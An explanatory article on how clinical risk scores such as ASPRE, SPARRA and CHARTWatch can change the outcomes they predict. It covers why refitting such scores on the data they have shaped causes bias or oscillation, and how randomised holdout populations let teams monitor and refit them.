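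The formal result covers a simple setting. Before the score, doctors treated either everyone or no one. The score sorts patients into two groups and doctors now treat only one of them, so care changes for just one group. The mix of patients stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a score self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays level or rises after deployment, and they prove that some scores are both self-fulfilling and harmful. If a treatment helps everyone, reserving it for patients with a good prognosis always produces a self-fulfilling score, and those who lose the treatment are worse off. This is true however accurate the score was on the original data. In their simulations, harmful scores appeared with ordinary treatment effects, and the AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

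In this setting, someone who knows the old treatment policy can tell from the change in AUROC whether the score did harm:

| Whom doctors treat under the score | Whom they treated before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
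| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

In the bottom row, which is the closest to a preventive score, a falling AUROC is a good sign. But few real scores fit the table's assumptions. Some women took aspirin before ASPRE, and a team worried about drift can hardly assume that its patients have stayed the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for retrospectively judging a score that a hospital deployed without a proper evaluation.

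Checking calibration would have revealed a problem at the cancer centre, since the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survived. The paper also proves that if a score is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has changed no outcomes. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or the changes in treatment make no difference. A preventive score that stays perfectly calibrated is therefore not preventing anything, provided that there is no drift. With drift, a score that does prevent events can stay perfectly calibrated by accident. If the baseline risk of the flagged patients in the first table had risen to 80%, and doctors prevented half of their events, there would still be 80 predicted events and 80 observed.

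In the intensive care review's ECMO example, the self-fulfilling prophecy also keeps the unit from noticing medical progress. Retraining lowers the transplant patients' predicted survival from 9% to 0%. ECMO might meanwhile improve enough to save some of them, but none of them receive it, so their deaths make the model look accurate.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise FDA and European guidance for concentrating on predictive performance, and want hospitals to put changes in treatment and patient outcomes first. But outcomes can also be misleading. Ansari and colleagues note that outcomes may improve because of the season or another change in care, or fail to improve because doctors ignore an accurate score.

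### Randomising predictions to look for an effect

Standard software for detecting drift does not identify its cause. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, tested two common detectors on simulated data in which predictions made certain cases more frequent. One, which monitors the data, could detect the change but not attribute it to the predictions. The other, which monitors the error rate, failed to detect the change every time, because self-fulfilling predictions need not increase errors.

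Their own detector assigns predictions in a fixed pattern regardless of the true risk, reverses the pattern at intervals, and checks whether the mix of incoming cases changes in response. It usually did not flag ordinary drift, but it failed on a dataset where only 0.172% of cases were positive. It also has to run before the feedback settles, because after that there is no change left to detect.

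Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, describe a simpler test that uses outcomes directly. Before deploying a model, a team assigns each person a prediction of 0 or 1 by coin toss, waits for the outcomes, and compares them between the two groups with a chi-squared test. Because the predictions are random, a significant difference means that they affected the outcomes. Comparing the groups that a real model labels high-risk and low-risk would not show this, since those groups differ from the start.

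In the simplest case, where the event rate is $\alpha_0$ after one prediction and $\alpha_1$ after the other, the number of people needed in each group is

$$N = 3.84 \times \frac{s(2-s)}{2(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}, \qquad s = \alpha_0+\alpha_1$$

for a test at the usual 5% level. Rates of 10% and 5% require about 213 people per group, while 10% and 9% require about 6,600. Even these numbers are optimistic. At that size the average result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect roughly half the time, and a conventional trial would recruit about twice as many. Gower-Winter and Krempl call the effects that are too small to find with the people available "regions of indistinguishability".

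They tested the method on simulated outcomes and on six public datasets, including ones on breast cancer, diabetes and loans, to which they added artificial effects. They also tested it on unaltered data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed some of its recommendations at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. The test detected an effect of position on clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. This shows that the test can work on real records, but a shopper's response to the position of an item is very different from a doctor's response to a risk score.

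The basic test also assumes that predictions affect everyone in much the same way. If a high score helps some patients and harms others, the effects may cancel out and go undetected. A positive result shows that predictions can change outcomes, but not how much of a particular fall in accuracy they caused. In a hospital, random predictions would mean telling doctors that some very sick patients were at low risk, which is harder to defend than withholding a score.

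### Reading the signs

A team that sees its score's accuracy fall should start by splitting the results by predicted risk, by date and by what doctors did.

| Sign | Points to | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Event rates change among unflagged patients as well as flagged ones | Drift | Doctors may have moved care from one group to the other |
| The change began before the score went live | Drift | Some doctors may have had early access |
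| Treatment rates stayed the same after deployment | Drift | Phone calls and other unrecorded responses |
| Events fall only among flagged patients, starting at launch | The score's effect | A new treatment for high-risk patients in the same months |
| Events fall most where doctors follow the score most closely | The score's effect | Those doctors may give better care in other ways |
| The extra treatments, multiplied by their known effect, account for the missing events | The score's effect | A poor estimate of the treatment's effect |

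The intensive care review recommends measuring how often clinicians follow a model's advice, because apparently poor accuracy combined with high adherence may be a sign of success. This combination doesn't prove that the model is working, since doctors can follow its advice and give a treatment that does nothing while the population becomes healthier for other reasons.

A lower AUROC, a lower PPV, worse overall calibration and an alarm on a control chart can each result from either a changed population or a score that is working. A fall in events among flagged patients is also ambiguous if a new guideline arrived at about the same time as the score, or if nobody recorded how doctors responded. Data from untreated patients cannot distinguish the two explanations when doctors treat nearly everyone at high risk.

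The team then needs a holdout population from the same months. It can calculate these patients' scores afterwards and look at those the score would have flagged. Suppose there are 200 of them. The 200 flagged patients in the first table had 40 events instead of the predicted 80. If these holdout patients had 80 events, baseline risk has not changed and the score accounts for the whole difference. If they had 40, the score prevented nothing and its estimates are out of date. If they had 60, drift removed 20 events and the score prevented another 20.

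## What goes wrong when the score is refitted on data it has shaped

A team without a holdout population may refit on the records it has. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show what a single refit could do, using an ASPRE example that they call somewhat exaggerated. Under usual care, women with certain covariates have a 60% risk of pre-eclampsia. Doctors who see a score of 60% give aspirin to nearly all of these women, and the risk drops to 2%, roughly the ordinary rate in pregnancy. After the refit, the score is 2%, so doctors pay the women no special attention, and the risk rises to about 70%.

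| Period | Score doctors see | Women taking aspirin | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the score | None | Some | 60% |
| First version | 60% | Nearly all | 2% |
| Refitted version | 2% | Almost none | 70% |

The final risk is higher than the original because usual care already included some aspirin. If the risk is 2% with aspirin and 70% without it, about one in seven women must have been taking it before the score existed. A score of 2% reassures the doctors of those women too, so the women end up worse off than they would have been without the score.

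Aspirin is not that effective, and few doctors would ignore every other warning sign. In the milder example used earlier, refitting lowered the score only from 18% to 11%, and even if every doctor then stopped prescribing, the risk could not exceed 20%. The error is in the same direction but does much less harm.

The usual checks would miss the problem in either case. If the team tests the refitted score on held-out current records, it predicts 2% for a group in which 2% had pre-eclampsia, which looks perfect. A silent trial, in which the new version runs for a few months without doctors seeing it, gives the same result because the outcomes still reflect the old version. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) uses simulation for this reason.

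### Refitting more than once

A third version, fitted to the records from the last row of the table, would give a risk of 70%. Doctors would start prescribing aspirin again, and the cycle would repeat. Liley and colleagues worked out what happens in general when a score is refitted repeatedly.

Take a group of people with the same covariates, and let $r_n$ be the score that version $n$ gives them. With plenty of data, the next version gives them the risk they ran while doctors were looking at $r_n$:

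$$r_{n+1} = h(r_n)$$

Here $h(r)$ is the group's risk when doctors see a score of $r$. For a preventive score, $h$ is decreasing, because doctors treat more when the score is higher, and treatment lowers the risk. If $h$ is also continuous, exactly one score $r^*$ satisfies $h(r^*) = r^*$. This fixed point is the stable score described earlier, which correctly predicts the risk that results when doctors see it.

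When there is only one treatment, $h$ has a simple form. Let $u$ be the untreated risk, $t$ the treated risk and $p(r)$ the chance of treatment at a score of $r$. Then

$$h(r) = u - (u-t)\,p(r)$$

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' patient with a risk of 50% untreated and 10% treated makes a convenient test case. Assume that nobody treated such patients before the score existed, so the first version gives 50%. Assume also that the chance of treatment is equal to the score, so $h(r) = 0.5 - 0.4r$. While doctors see 50%, half of these patients receive treatment and their average risk is 30%, so the second version gives 30%. Fewer then receive treatment, and the third version gives 38%. The next two give 34.8% and 36.1%, and the scores settle near 35.7%. (A stable score of 30%, the figure that Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues mention, would require doctors to be keener and treat half of the patients who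 score 30%.)

Suppose instead that doctors treat everyone who scores above 20% and nobody else. The first version gives 50%, so doctors treat all of these patients and their risk falls to 10%. The second version gives 10%, so doctors treat none of them and the risk returns to 50%. The score alternates between 50% and 10% for as long as the team keeps refitting.

Liley and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, repeated refitting always makes the scores either converge or tend towards a stable oscillation between two values. This is because $h$ is decreasing, and applying a decreasing function twice gives an increasing one, so every second version moves steadily in one direction. In the first case above, the odd-numbered versions fall (50%, 38%, 36.1%) while the even-numbered ones rise (30%, 34.8%). Both sequences stay between 0 and 1, so each approaches a limit. If the limits are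 the same, the scores converge, and otherwise they tend towards oscillating between the two.

The slope of $h$ decides which happens:

- If $h'(r^*) < -1$, the scores oscillate, unless the first one happens to land exactly on the fixed point.
- If $-1 < h'(r) \le 0$ at every $r$, the scores converge from any starting point.

With a single treatment, the slope is $-(u-t)\,p'(r)$, which is minus the benefit of treatment multiplied by the rate at which the chance of treatment rises with the score. For the patient above, the benefit is 40 percentage points, so the slope is steeper than −1 if the chance of treatment rises by more than 2.5 points for each extra point of score. When the chance of treatment equalled the score, it rose by one point for each extra point of score.

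The theorem assumes a smooth response, so it does not cover a hard threshold, which has no fixed point. But a merely steep response behaves the same way. Suppose the chance of treatment rises evenly from zero at a score of 10% to certainty at 30%. The fixed point is 23.3% and the slope there is −2, so each refit doubles the distance from it. If a team started with a score of 23%, close to the fixed point, the next versions would give 24%, 22%, 26%, 18%, 34%, 10% and 50%, then alternate between 10% and 50%.

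Treatments with a small benefit can also cause oscillation if the threshold is sharp. For example, a statin might lower patients' risk from 12% to 9%, and doctors might offer it to everyone above 10%. If all these patients accept, the refitted score is 9% and the offers stop. If only half accept, the refitted score is 10.5%, still above the threshold, so the offers continue and the score stays steady.

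### Why neither ending serves patients

Liley and colleagues argue that neither convergence nor oscillation is desirable. A converged score looks successful because it is well calibrated, but it leaves the patient in the first example at higher risk than the original score would. At convergence, the patient has a 35.7% chance of treatment and a 35.7% risk. If the team had never refitted the score, doctors would still see 50%, the patient would have a 50% chance of treatment, and the risk would be 30%.

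Convergence also sends treatment to the wrong people. Suppose there are 100 patients like that one and another 100 whose risk is also 50% untreated but falls only to 40% with treatment. The second group's stable score is higher, at 45.5%, because treatment reduces their risk less, so the patients who benefit less are more likely to be treated. Under the stable scores, about 81 of the 200 patients receive treatment. The table shows how many patients would have the outcome under this allocation and two others that treat the same number.

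| How 81 treatments are allocated | Treated in responsive group | Treated in less responsive group | Total with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the stable scores | 36 | 45 | 81 |
| Equally | about 41 | about 41 | 80 |
| All to the responsive group | 81 | 0 | 68 |

Choosing patients at random would do slightly better than using the stable scores. An accurate estimate of baseline risk would do no better than random choice in this example, because both groups start at 50%, but it would not favour the patients whom treatment helps least.

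Oscillation is harder on the individual patient. Under the 20% threshold, a patient whose risk would have stayed at 10% if the team had kept the first version instead has a 10% risk in one epoch (the period during which one version is in use) and a 50% risk in the next. The score is also wrong every time, since doctors see 50% when the risk is 10% and 10% when it is 50%. This happens only to patients who respond well enough to treatment for their risk to fall below the threshold. If treatment lowers a patient's risk from 60% to 30%, the refitted score of 30% is still above the threshold and the treatment continues.

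An epoch can last a decade. Public Health Scotland used version 3 of SPARRA from 2013 to 2023 without updating the model, according to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024). A patient who lost extra care because of a misleading version might wait ten years for the next version.

### How a better model can do worse

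More data or a better algorithm may not prevent these errors. Liley and colleagues show that actual performance can worsen even when the fitting method improves.

Suppose a hospital's first model was crude and gave 42% to the patient whose untreated risk was 50%. The score was eight percentage points too low but still well above the 20% threshold, so doctors treated the patient. Years later, the team refits the model with ten times as many records and a more powerful algorithm, and it correctly estimates the patient's current risk, with treatment, at 10%. The error on the test set has fallen from eight points to zero. Once the new version is in use, doctors stop the treatment, the patient's risk returns to 50%, and the score is 40 points too low. A less accurate refit that gave 25% would have kept the patient on treatment. More data cannot correct this error, because it only makes the team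 more certain of the 10%.

Comparing two versions on current records can also mislead, because the old version may look worse than it is. For example, a team developed version 4 of SPARRA, a national score, while general practitioners could see version 3. The team used records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, and version 4 had an AUROC of 0.80 on test data, against 0.78 for version 3. Among the 50,000 people each version ranked highest, version 4 included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission or die.

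Version 3 could have caused some of that gap, if practices kept some of the people it flagged out of hospital. For this to explain the whole gap, though, practices would have had to prevent about 4,000 admissions among people whom only version 3 ranked so highly. Medicine reviews and phone calls seem unlikely to have prevented that many, so most of the improvement is probably real. The paper describes safely updating a score already in use as a continuing challenge.

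### Simulated intensive care units

Researchers have measured the effect of retraining mainly by altering real hospital records as if doctors had acted on a model. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, used 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission. They varied how often the simulated doctors followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked, then trained or retrained models on the altered records.

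The researchers judged each model at a threshold that caught 90% of the patients who would have the outcome. After one retraining, the mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity. If it had originally left 80 of every 100 survivors unflagged, a 39% loss would reduce that to 49 and raise false alarms from 20 to 51.

The retrained model has learned to underestimate risk but raises more false alarms, probably because its sensitivity is held fixed. It gives lower scores to some very sick patients because doctors saved others like them. To keep catching nine in ten deaths, the hospital must lower its threshold, and it then also flags many healthier patients. If it kept the old threshold, it would have fewer false alarms but miss more of the patients who are going to die.

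When one model succeeds in changing outcomes, a new model can perform worse. In a second scenario, Vaid and colleagues built a mortality model from records collected after a kidney-injury model had been in use, and the mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. If a hospital counted the kidney model as part of usual care, a mortality model built on those records would be reliable only while the kidney model remained in use.

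The ranges are wide because the results depend on how doctors respond and how well treatment works. The team acknowledges that hospitals rarely know either in advance. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. They advise simulating a model's updating strategy at each site where a hospital plans to use it, as reported in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid also urges health systems to start tracking the patients whom predictions affect.

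### When false alarms come true

When a high score leads doctors to withhold treatment, as in the ECMO example, $h$ is increasing, and successive refits move the score in one direction instead of back and forth.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated refitting a model on outcomes it had influenced, using records of 31,269 intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, about 10% of whom died. In their scenario, the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctor believes it and switches to palliative care, and the patient dies as a result. In each new batch of records, they therefore changed a survivor's outcome to death whenever the model had predicted death and the doctor trusted it. They then updated the model and repeated the process with the next batch.

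A model updated every year predicted better than one left unchanged since 1997 when the outcomes were unaltered, but worse when they were altered. The team could not have relied on the AUROC to detect this. In a run with logistic regression, the AUROC stayed level over about fifty updates while the false positive rate kept climbing from 20%. The model still ranked patients in much the same order but predicted death for more and more of them.

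Refitting on only the most recent year's data was among the worst ways to update the score. Earlier research had recommended this method for the same hospital because it adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. That advice was sound when drift was the only problem. Refitting on all the data slowed the rise in false positives because the original records diluted the outcomes the score had altered.

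In their 2022 paper, Adam and colleagues looked for model features that make this worse, assuming the worst case, in which every false alarm comes true. When the false positive rate started at 20%, a neural network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, although the network performed better when outcomes were unaltered and there was enough data. The network's flexibility let it learn the false outcomes more thoroughly. Standard methods of restraining a network, such as dropout and weight decay, slowed the decline considerably. When the starting rate was 10%, the difference between simple and complex models was no longer clear.

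Doctors' scepticism also helped. The team compared a model whose false alarms came true only half the time with one whose higher threshold produced half as many false alarms, all of which came true. Both began with about the same number of false outcomes, but the first degraded noticeably less. Overruling alarms at random corrects errors across the whole range of scores, while a higher threshold removes only those just above the original threshold.

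These two papers are less relevant to QRISK3 or ASPRE. Adam and colleagues excluded cases in which a correct prediction leads doctors to prevent the outcome, calling that a fundamentally different phenomenon. Their results apply to scores that could lead a hospital to give up on treating a patient.

### Where the recursion is too simple

In their basic recursion, Liley and colleagues assume that each epoch brings new patients whom earlier versions of the score have not affected. This is nearly true of ASPRE, since most pregnancies are new to the system, but far from true of SPARRA, which scores almost the whole Scottish population every month.

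A returning patient who started a drug under the first version of the score may well still be taking it under the second, whatever their new score is. Their risk then stays at 10%, and so does their score. The harm falls instead on new patients with the same covariates, who also score 10% but have never had the drug.

Past treatment can also change the model's inputs. Two of the most influential inputs to SPARRA version 4 are the time since a person's last emergency admission and their number of earlier visits to accident and emergency. A practice that prevents an admission this year therefore lowers the patient's score next year, even if the team never refits the model and the illness is no better. The lower score is right if the patient has become more stable, but wrong if only the extra care is keeping them out of hospital.

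The recursion also assumes that doctors always respond to a given score in the same way. Real doctors would notice if a patient's score fell from 50% to 10% while the patient looked just as ill. In their 2020 simulations, Adam and colleagues let doctors' trust fall as the model's false positive rate rose. This slowed the damage for gradient-boosted tree models but not for random forests, whose errors did not show up in the data the simulated doctors used to judge them. Distrust can stop an oscillation by making doctors respond less to the score, but doctors who no longer respond to it get no benefit from it.

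Habits can have a similar effect. After years of giving aspirin to a certain kind of patient, doctors may continue even when the score no longer prompts them. The drug has then become part of usual care, so baseline risk has fallen. A refitted score that shows the lower risk would be correct for these patients as long as the habit lasts.

A third simplification is that each version uses only the latest epoch's records, whereas many teams would pool old and new data. For the patient with the 20% threshold, pooling equal amounts of data from every period gives scores of 50%, 30%, 23.3%, 20% and 26%. The patient goes without treatment in one epoch out of four instead of every other epoch. Adam and colleagues found in 2022 that frequent updates did no more damage than rare ones if the team kept all its data, but did much more if it dropped old records as new ones arrived. However, old records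 also preserve the outdated patterns that the refit was supposed to remove.

Finally, $h$ depends only on a person's own score, which is unrealistic when a clinic has a fixed number of appointments. Suppose it can treat only one of two equally large groups. Treatment would lower one group's risk from 50% to 10% and the other's from 40% to 10%. The clinic first treats the 50% group, whose refitted score is then 10%, so next time it treats the 40% group. Each further refit switches the appointments to the other group, so in every second epoch the clinic treats the group that benefits less.

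### When the bias is small

A naive refit does little harm if the score has changed little. With one treatment, the bias from a single refit is

$$g(x) - f(x) = -(u-t)\,(p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}})$$

where $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ are the shares of people with covariates $x$ who received treatment before and after the score came into use. A weak treatment is enough on its own to keep the bias small, and so is a weak response to the score.

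The next table shows the refitted score for patients with a baseline risk of 40%, none of whom received treatment before the score existed.

| Share of patients treated because of the score | Treatment prevents 10% of events | Treatment prevents 50% | Treatment prevents 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.6% | 38% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 38% | 30% | 22% |
| 90% | 36.4% | 22% | 7.6% |

Evidence from one hospital suggests that some scores belong near the top left. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used a model called CHARTWatch since October 2020 to predict which patients on its medical wards will deteriorate. Before deciding whether to retrain it, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts (*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*). Clinicians classed 36 of the alerts as expected,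 agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. Whether they agreed with an alert was associated with what they did next.

The team then simulated retraining with a range of values for how often an alert saved a patient who would otherwise have deteriorated. A rate of 10% came closest to what they had seen on the wards. The simulated model flagged 70 of every 100 patients who were going to deteriorate, so at that rate alerts would save seven of them. At 50%, the highest rate the team tried, alerts would save 35.

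Each retraining of CHARTWatch changed the AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over successive retrainings. In Liley and colleagues' recursion, by contrast, the first refit of a moderately effective score overshoots and the next partly corrects it. CHARTWatch's losses may build up because altered outcomes make up a growing share of the training data. Whether or not that is the cause, later retrainings may do harm even if the first did not.

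The 10% rate is also uncertain because it relies on clinicians and chart reviewers judging what would have happened without an alert, and because a sample of 100 alerts contains few rescues. The AUROC also tends to understate this bias, since it reflects only the ranking.

This weakness matters for a remedy that Colacci and colleagues tested. They removed every patient who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since the alert might have prevented the deterioration, and this appeared to help. But suppose that 200 patients had alerts and 40 of them deteriorated. Removing the other 160 leaves only alerted patients who deteriorated, and a model trained on them would greatly overestimate the risk for similar patients. It might still rank patients well while giving probabilities that are useless to anyone working with a threshold. In 2020, Adam and colleagues had instead removed every patient the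 model flagged, whatever the outcome. This avoids selecting patients by outcome, but it removes most of the recent data on the people at highest risk.

Even a small bias can matter to patients close to a threshold. Someone with a baseline risk of 10.4% qualifies for a statin under a 10% rule, but a refit that understates the risk by a twentieth gives 9.9%, and they no longer qualify. The error can also be large in one group even when the average error is small, for instance if most practices ignore the score but a few act on it for every frail patient.

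A team that records treatments and knows roughly how well they work can use that information to estimate the bias before refitting and to simulate several rounds of updating. St. Michael's had to question staff about individual alerts to make this estimate. The SPARRA team cannot make it from its records, because they omit so much of what practices do in response to the score.

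## Setting up a holdout population

With a holdout population, a team can refit a score like SPARRA without knowing how doctors responded to it.

### The procedure

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worked out a plan for ASPRE, the pre-eclampsia score, assuming that a health service refits it every five years. For ASPRE, the steps would be:

1. Define who is eligible. This should be everyone who would otherwise get a score, which here means every woman who attends a first scan. Any exclusions should come before the random draw, so that they apply equally to both groups.
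2. Choose the unit of randomisation, either individual women or whole maternity units, and draw the holdout population at random.
3. Suppress the score but not the treatment. Nobody calculates a held-out woman's score, and she doesn't appear on any list or alert based on it. She can still have aspirin.
4. Give usual care. Her doctor decides about aspirin without the score, as before ASPRE. If the protocol banned aspirin, the data would show untreated risk instead of baseline risk.
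5. Record her covariates at the scan and, later, whether she developed pre-eclampsia. Staff must take the same measurements as for everyone else, because the new version will need them as inputs.
6. Refit the model on the held-out women only. In the ASPRE plan, this means ignoring most of the 400,000 or so pregnancies in each five-year epoch.
7. Release the new version for use with everyone outside the next holdout population.
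8. Draw a new holdout population towards the end of the next epoch.

### Why the outcomes estimate baseline risk

Each person has two possible outcomes, $Y^0$ if their doctor has no score and $Y^1$ if the doctor has one. Let $H=1$ mean that the person is in the holdout population. Then, for people with covariates $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x, H=1] = \mathbb{E}[Y^0 \mid X=x, H=1] = \mathbb{E}[Y^0 \mid X=x] = f(x)$$

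The first step requires that the score has had no effect on held-out people. The second holds because held-out people are drawn at random, so those with covariates $x$ are on average as healthy as others with the same covariates. In Liley and colleagues' causal diagram, the holdout population has only the original path from $X$ to $Y$.

This makes the outcomes an unbiased guide to baseline risk during the months when the team collected them. Baseline risk then goes on drifting. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume that it changes by no more than some amount $\alpha$ per year for people with any given covariates. If the team collects its data over the last $s$ years before release, the average risk over that period, $F(x)$, is close to the risk on the day of release:

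$$|F(x) - f_{\text{release}}(x)| \le \alpha s$$

Suppose a group's baseline risk rises by half a percentage point a year. If the team holds out a few people at a time throughout a five-year epoch, its data will be two and a half years old on average, and the new score will start 1.25 points too low. If it holds out the same number of people in the last six months, the score will start only about 0.1 points too low. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore recommend holding people out late in the epoch. They also suggest using a holdout to reset a score after a shock.

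A holdout taken late in the epoch is less useful for monitoring, because investigating a change in accuracy requires held-out people from the same months. A team could keep a small holdout running throughout the epoch and enlarge it near the end.

### Individuals, whole practices or volunteers

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of choosing people for a holdout set. The paper describes a simple random sample of individuals as statistically ideal because it introduces no bias.

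The team can instead randomise clusters, such as practices or hospitals. This is also unbiased if chance alone decides which clusters to hold out, but the data contain less information. Patients at the same hospital share its doctors and local conditions, so their outcomes tend to be alike. The intracluster correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. If $n$ people come from clusters of $m$ people each, the standard formula for the effective sample size is

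$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The table applies this to a holdout of 10,000 pregnant women, with invented values of $\rho$.

| How the team chooses 10,000 women | Effective size, ρ = 0.001 | Effective size, ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Individually | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 maternity units, 500 women each | about 6,700 | about 1,700 |
| 2 maternity units, 5,000 women each | about 1,700 | about 200 |

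At a correlation of 0.01, a maternity unit never provides more information than 100 independent women would, however many it treats. Holding out many units for a few weeks is therefore much better than holding out two units for a year. The formula applies to estimates of the overall level of risk. The loss of information is usually smaller when estimating the effect of a predictor such as blood pressure, which varies among women at the same unit. These figures are only a rough guide, because Chislett and colleagues regard a precise comparison of the sampling methods as an open problem.

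With few clusters, the holdout group can also be unrepresentative by chance. Chislett and colleagues note that health varies widely across the UK, which makes this more likely. Differences in age or blood pressure matter less, because the model accounts for them. The team should use records from before the score existed to check whether patients with the same covariates had the same outcomes in both sets of practices. Pairing similar practices and holding out one from each pair reduces the problem.

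Using volunteers introduces a bias that a larger sample cannot remove. In the earlier aspirin example, the women's baseline risk is 18%. Suppose that half of them have a healthier diet, which nobody records, and a risk of 12%, while the rest have a risk of 24%. If three-quarters of the volunteers come from the healthier half, their average risk is 15%. Recruiting ten times as many volunteers would make the team's estimate more precise, but it would still center on 15% instead of 18%.

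Using volunteers would do less harm if they differed from other women only in their recorded covariates, because the model estimates risk for women with given covariates. Chislett and colleagues point out that a team can balance volunteers only on characteristics it has recorded. Volunteers could also leave the holdout and ask for their score, and those who feel unwell may well be the most likely to do so. If the team then drops them from the data, the remaining volunteers will look healthier still.

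### When the score reaches held-out patients

Doctors who see scores every day may learn which patients usually score highly and start treating similar patients who have no score. If a share $c$ of held-out people get the care they would have had with a score, and these people are otherwise typical, the holdout data give

$$(1-c)\,f(x) + c\,g(x)$$

In the aspirin example, if the score influences the care of one in five held-out women, the refit gives a risk of 16.6%, which is much closer to the baseline risk of 18% than the 11% from a naive refit.

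The team can look for this by calculating held-out women's scores afterwards and comparing the scores with prescriptions. If aspirin use rises sharply at the score's threshold, but did not before ASPRE, doctors have probably learned the pattern.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues are not very worried about this, because a lasting habit becomes part of usual care. The estimate is wrong only if the habit fades after the team has collected its data. They suggest giving held-out patients their own doctors, who see no scores, but this works only if those doctors have not carried over habits from an earlier epoch. That may be unrealistic for a holdout late in a five-year epoch, because its doctors could have been using the score for more than four years.

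Staff can also end up seeing a held-out patient's score. Evans, Dale and colleagues (2021), in *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice*, interviewed staff at 18 practices in south Wales about PRISM, a score that predicts emergency admissions. Staff typically printed a list of the highest-risk patients or saved it in a spreadsheet, and a few practices added a pop-up warning to these patients' records. If a health service later held out some of these patients, switching off the software would not remove the lists or pop-ups. The service would have to find and delete them, and check access logs for anyone looking up a held-out patient.

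Held-out patients can also lose care they would have had before the score existed. Suppose a clinic gives its forty extra appointments a week to high scorers. A held-out patient whom the doctor would once have chosen may now get none. Her risk is then higher than it would be under usual care, so the holdout overstates baseline risk. If this is happening, held-out patients will get less treatment than similar patients did before the score was introduced. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume that a score does not affect people who don't have one, which they think is generally reasonable in complex settings such as medicine.

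Holding out whole clinics deals with this, because held-out patients then don't compete with scored patients for the same appointments, and it also makes leaks less likely. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* suggests randomising whole units, hospitals or teams when testing a model. But as the table shows, a health service may need to hold out many more people to get the same precision.

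### Slow outcomes and rare patients

A team can refit only after the outcomes are known. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume about 80,000 pregnancies a year. At that rate, a team that held out every woman who came for a scan would reach 10,000 in six or seven weeks. The last of them would give birth about six months later, so the team would have to start at least eight months before the new version's planned release. The SPARRA team would have to suppress twelve monthly scores in a row for each held-out person.

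For QRISK3, the full outcome takes ten years to observe, and by then the holdout's estimates of baseline risk would be out of date. Many patients would also change doctors or come across their score in some other way in that time.

Using an earlier outcome helps with some questions. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a prevention programme for people with a high ten-year risk of heart disease, and proposes judging it after six months by outcomes such as the change in cholesterol. This can show whether the programme is doing something useful, but it doesn't provide new ten-year probabilities. A QRISK3 team could count heart attacks and strokes in the first two years of a holdout and scale the old predictions to match, but it would have to assume that risk in the later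 years had changed in the same proportion.

A random holdout may also contain too few of the patients who matter most. In the Welsh trial described below, only 1,129 of about 230,000 patients were in PRISM's highest-risk group. A random holdout of 10,000 people from that population would include about 49 of them, far too few to estimate how the score's 37 variables affect their risk. Estimates for this group would be very uncertain, but the group is so small that the new score could still look well calibrated overall.

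The team can give such patients a higher chance of being in the holdout. The estimate of $f(x)$ remains unbiased as long as that chance depends only on covariates in the model. But this withholds the score more often from the people most likely to need it. The team could also add data from earlier holdouts, which Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues leave for future work. They warn that even perfect knowledge of past risk does not show how risk has changed since.

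### People who went without treatment or a score

Patients who were scored but not treated cannot replace a deliberate holdout. In the aspirin example, even if chance had decided which women went untreated, their outcomes would show the untreated risk of 20%, not the baseline risk of 18%.

Doctors decide whom to treat, and they use information that the model doesn't have. They may leave a woman untreated because she looks healthy, which makes the estimate too low, or because another illness rules out aspirin, which could make it too high. If they follow a threshold strictly, there are no untreated women above it to learn from. Randomising the aspirin itself could solve this, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider that worse than a holdout because it forces a treatment decision on patients whose doctors might have chosen differently.

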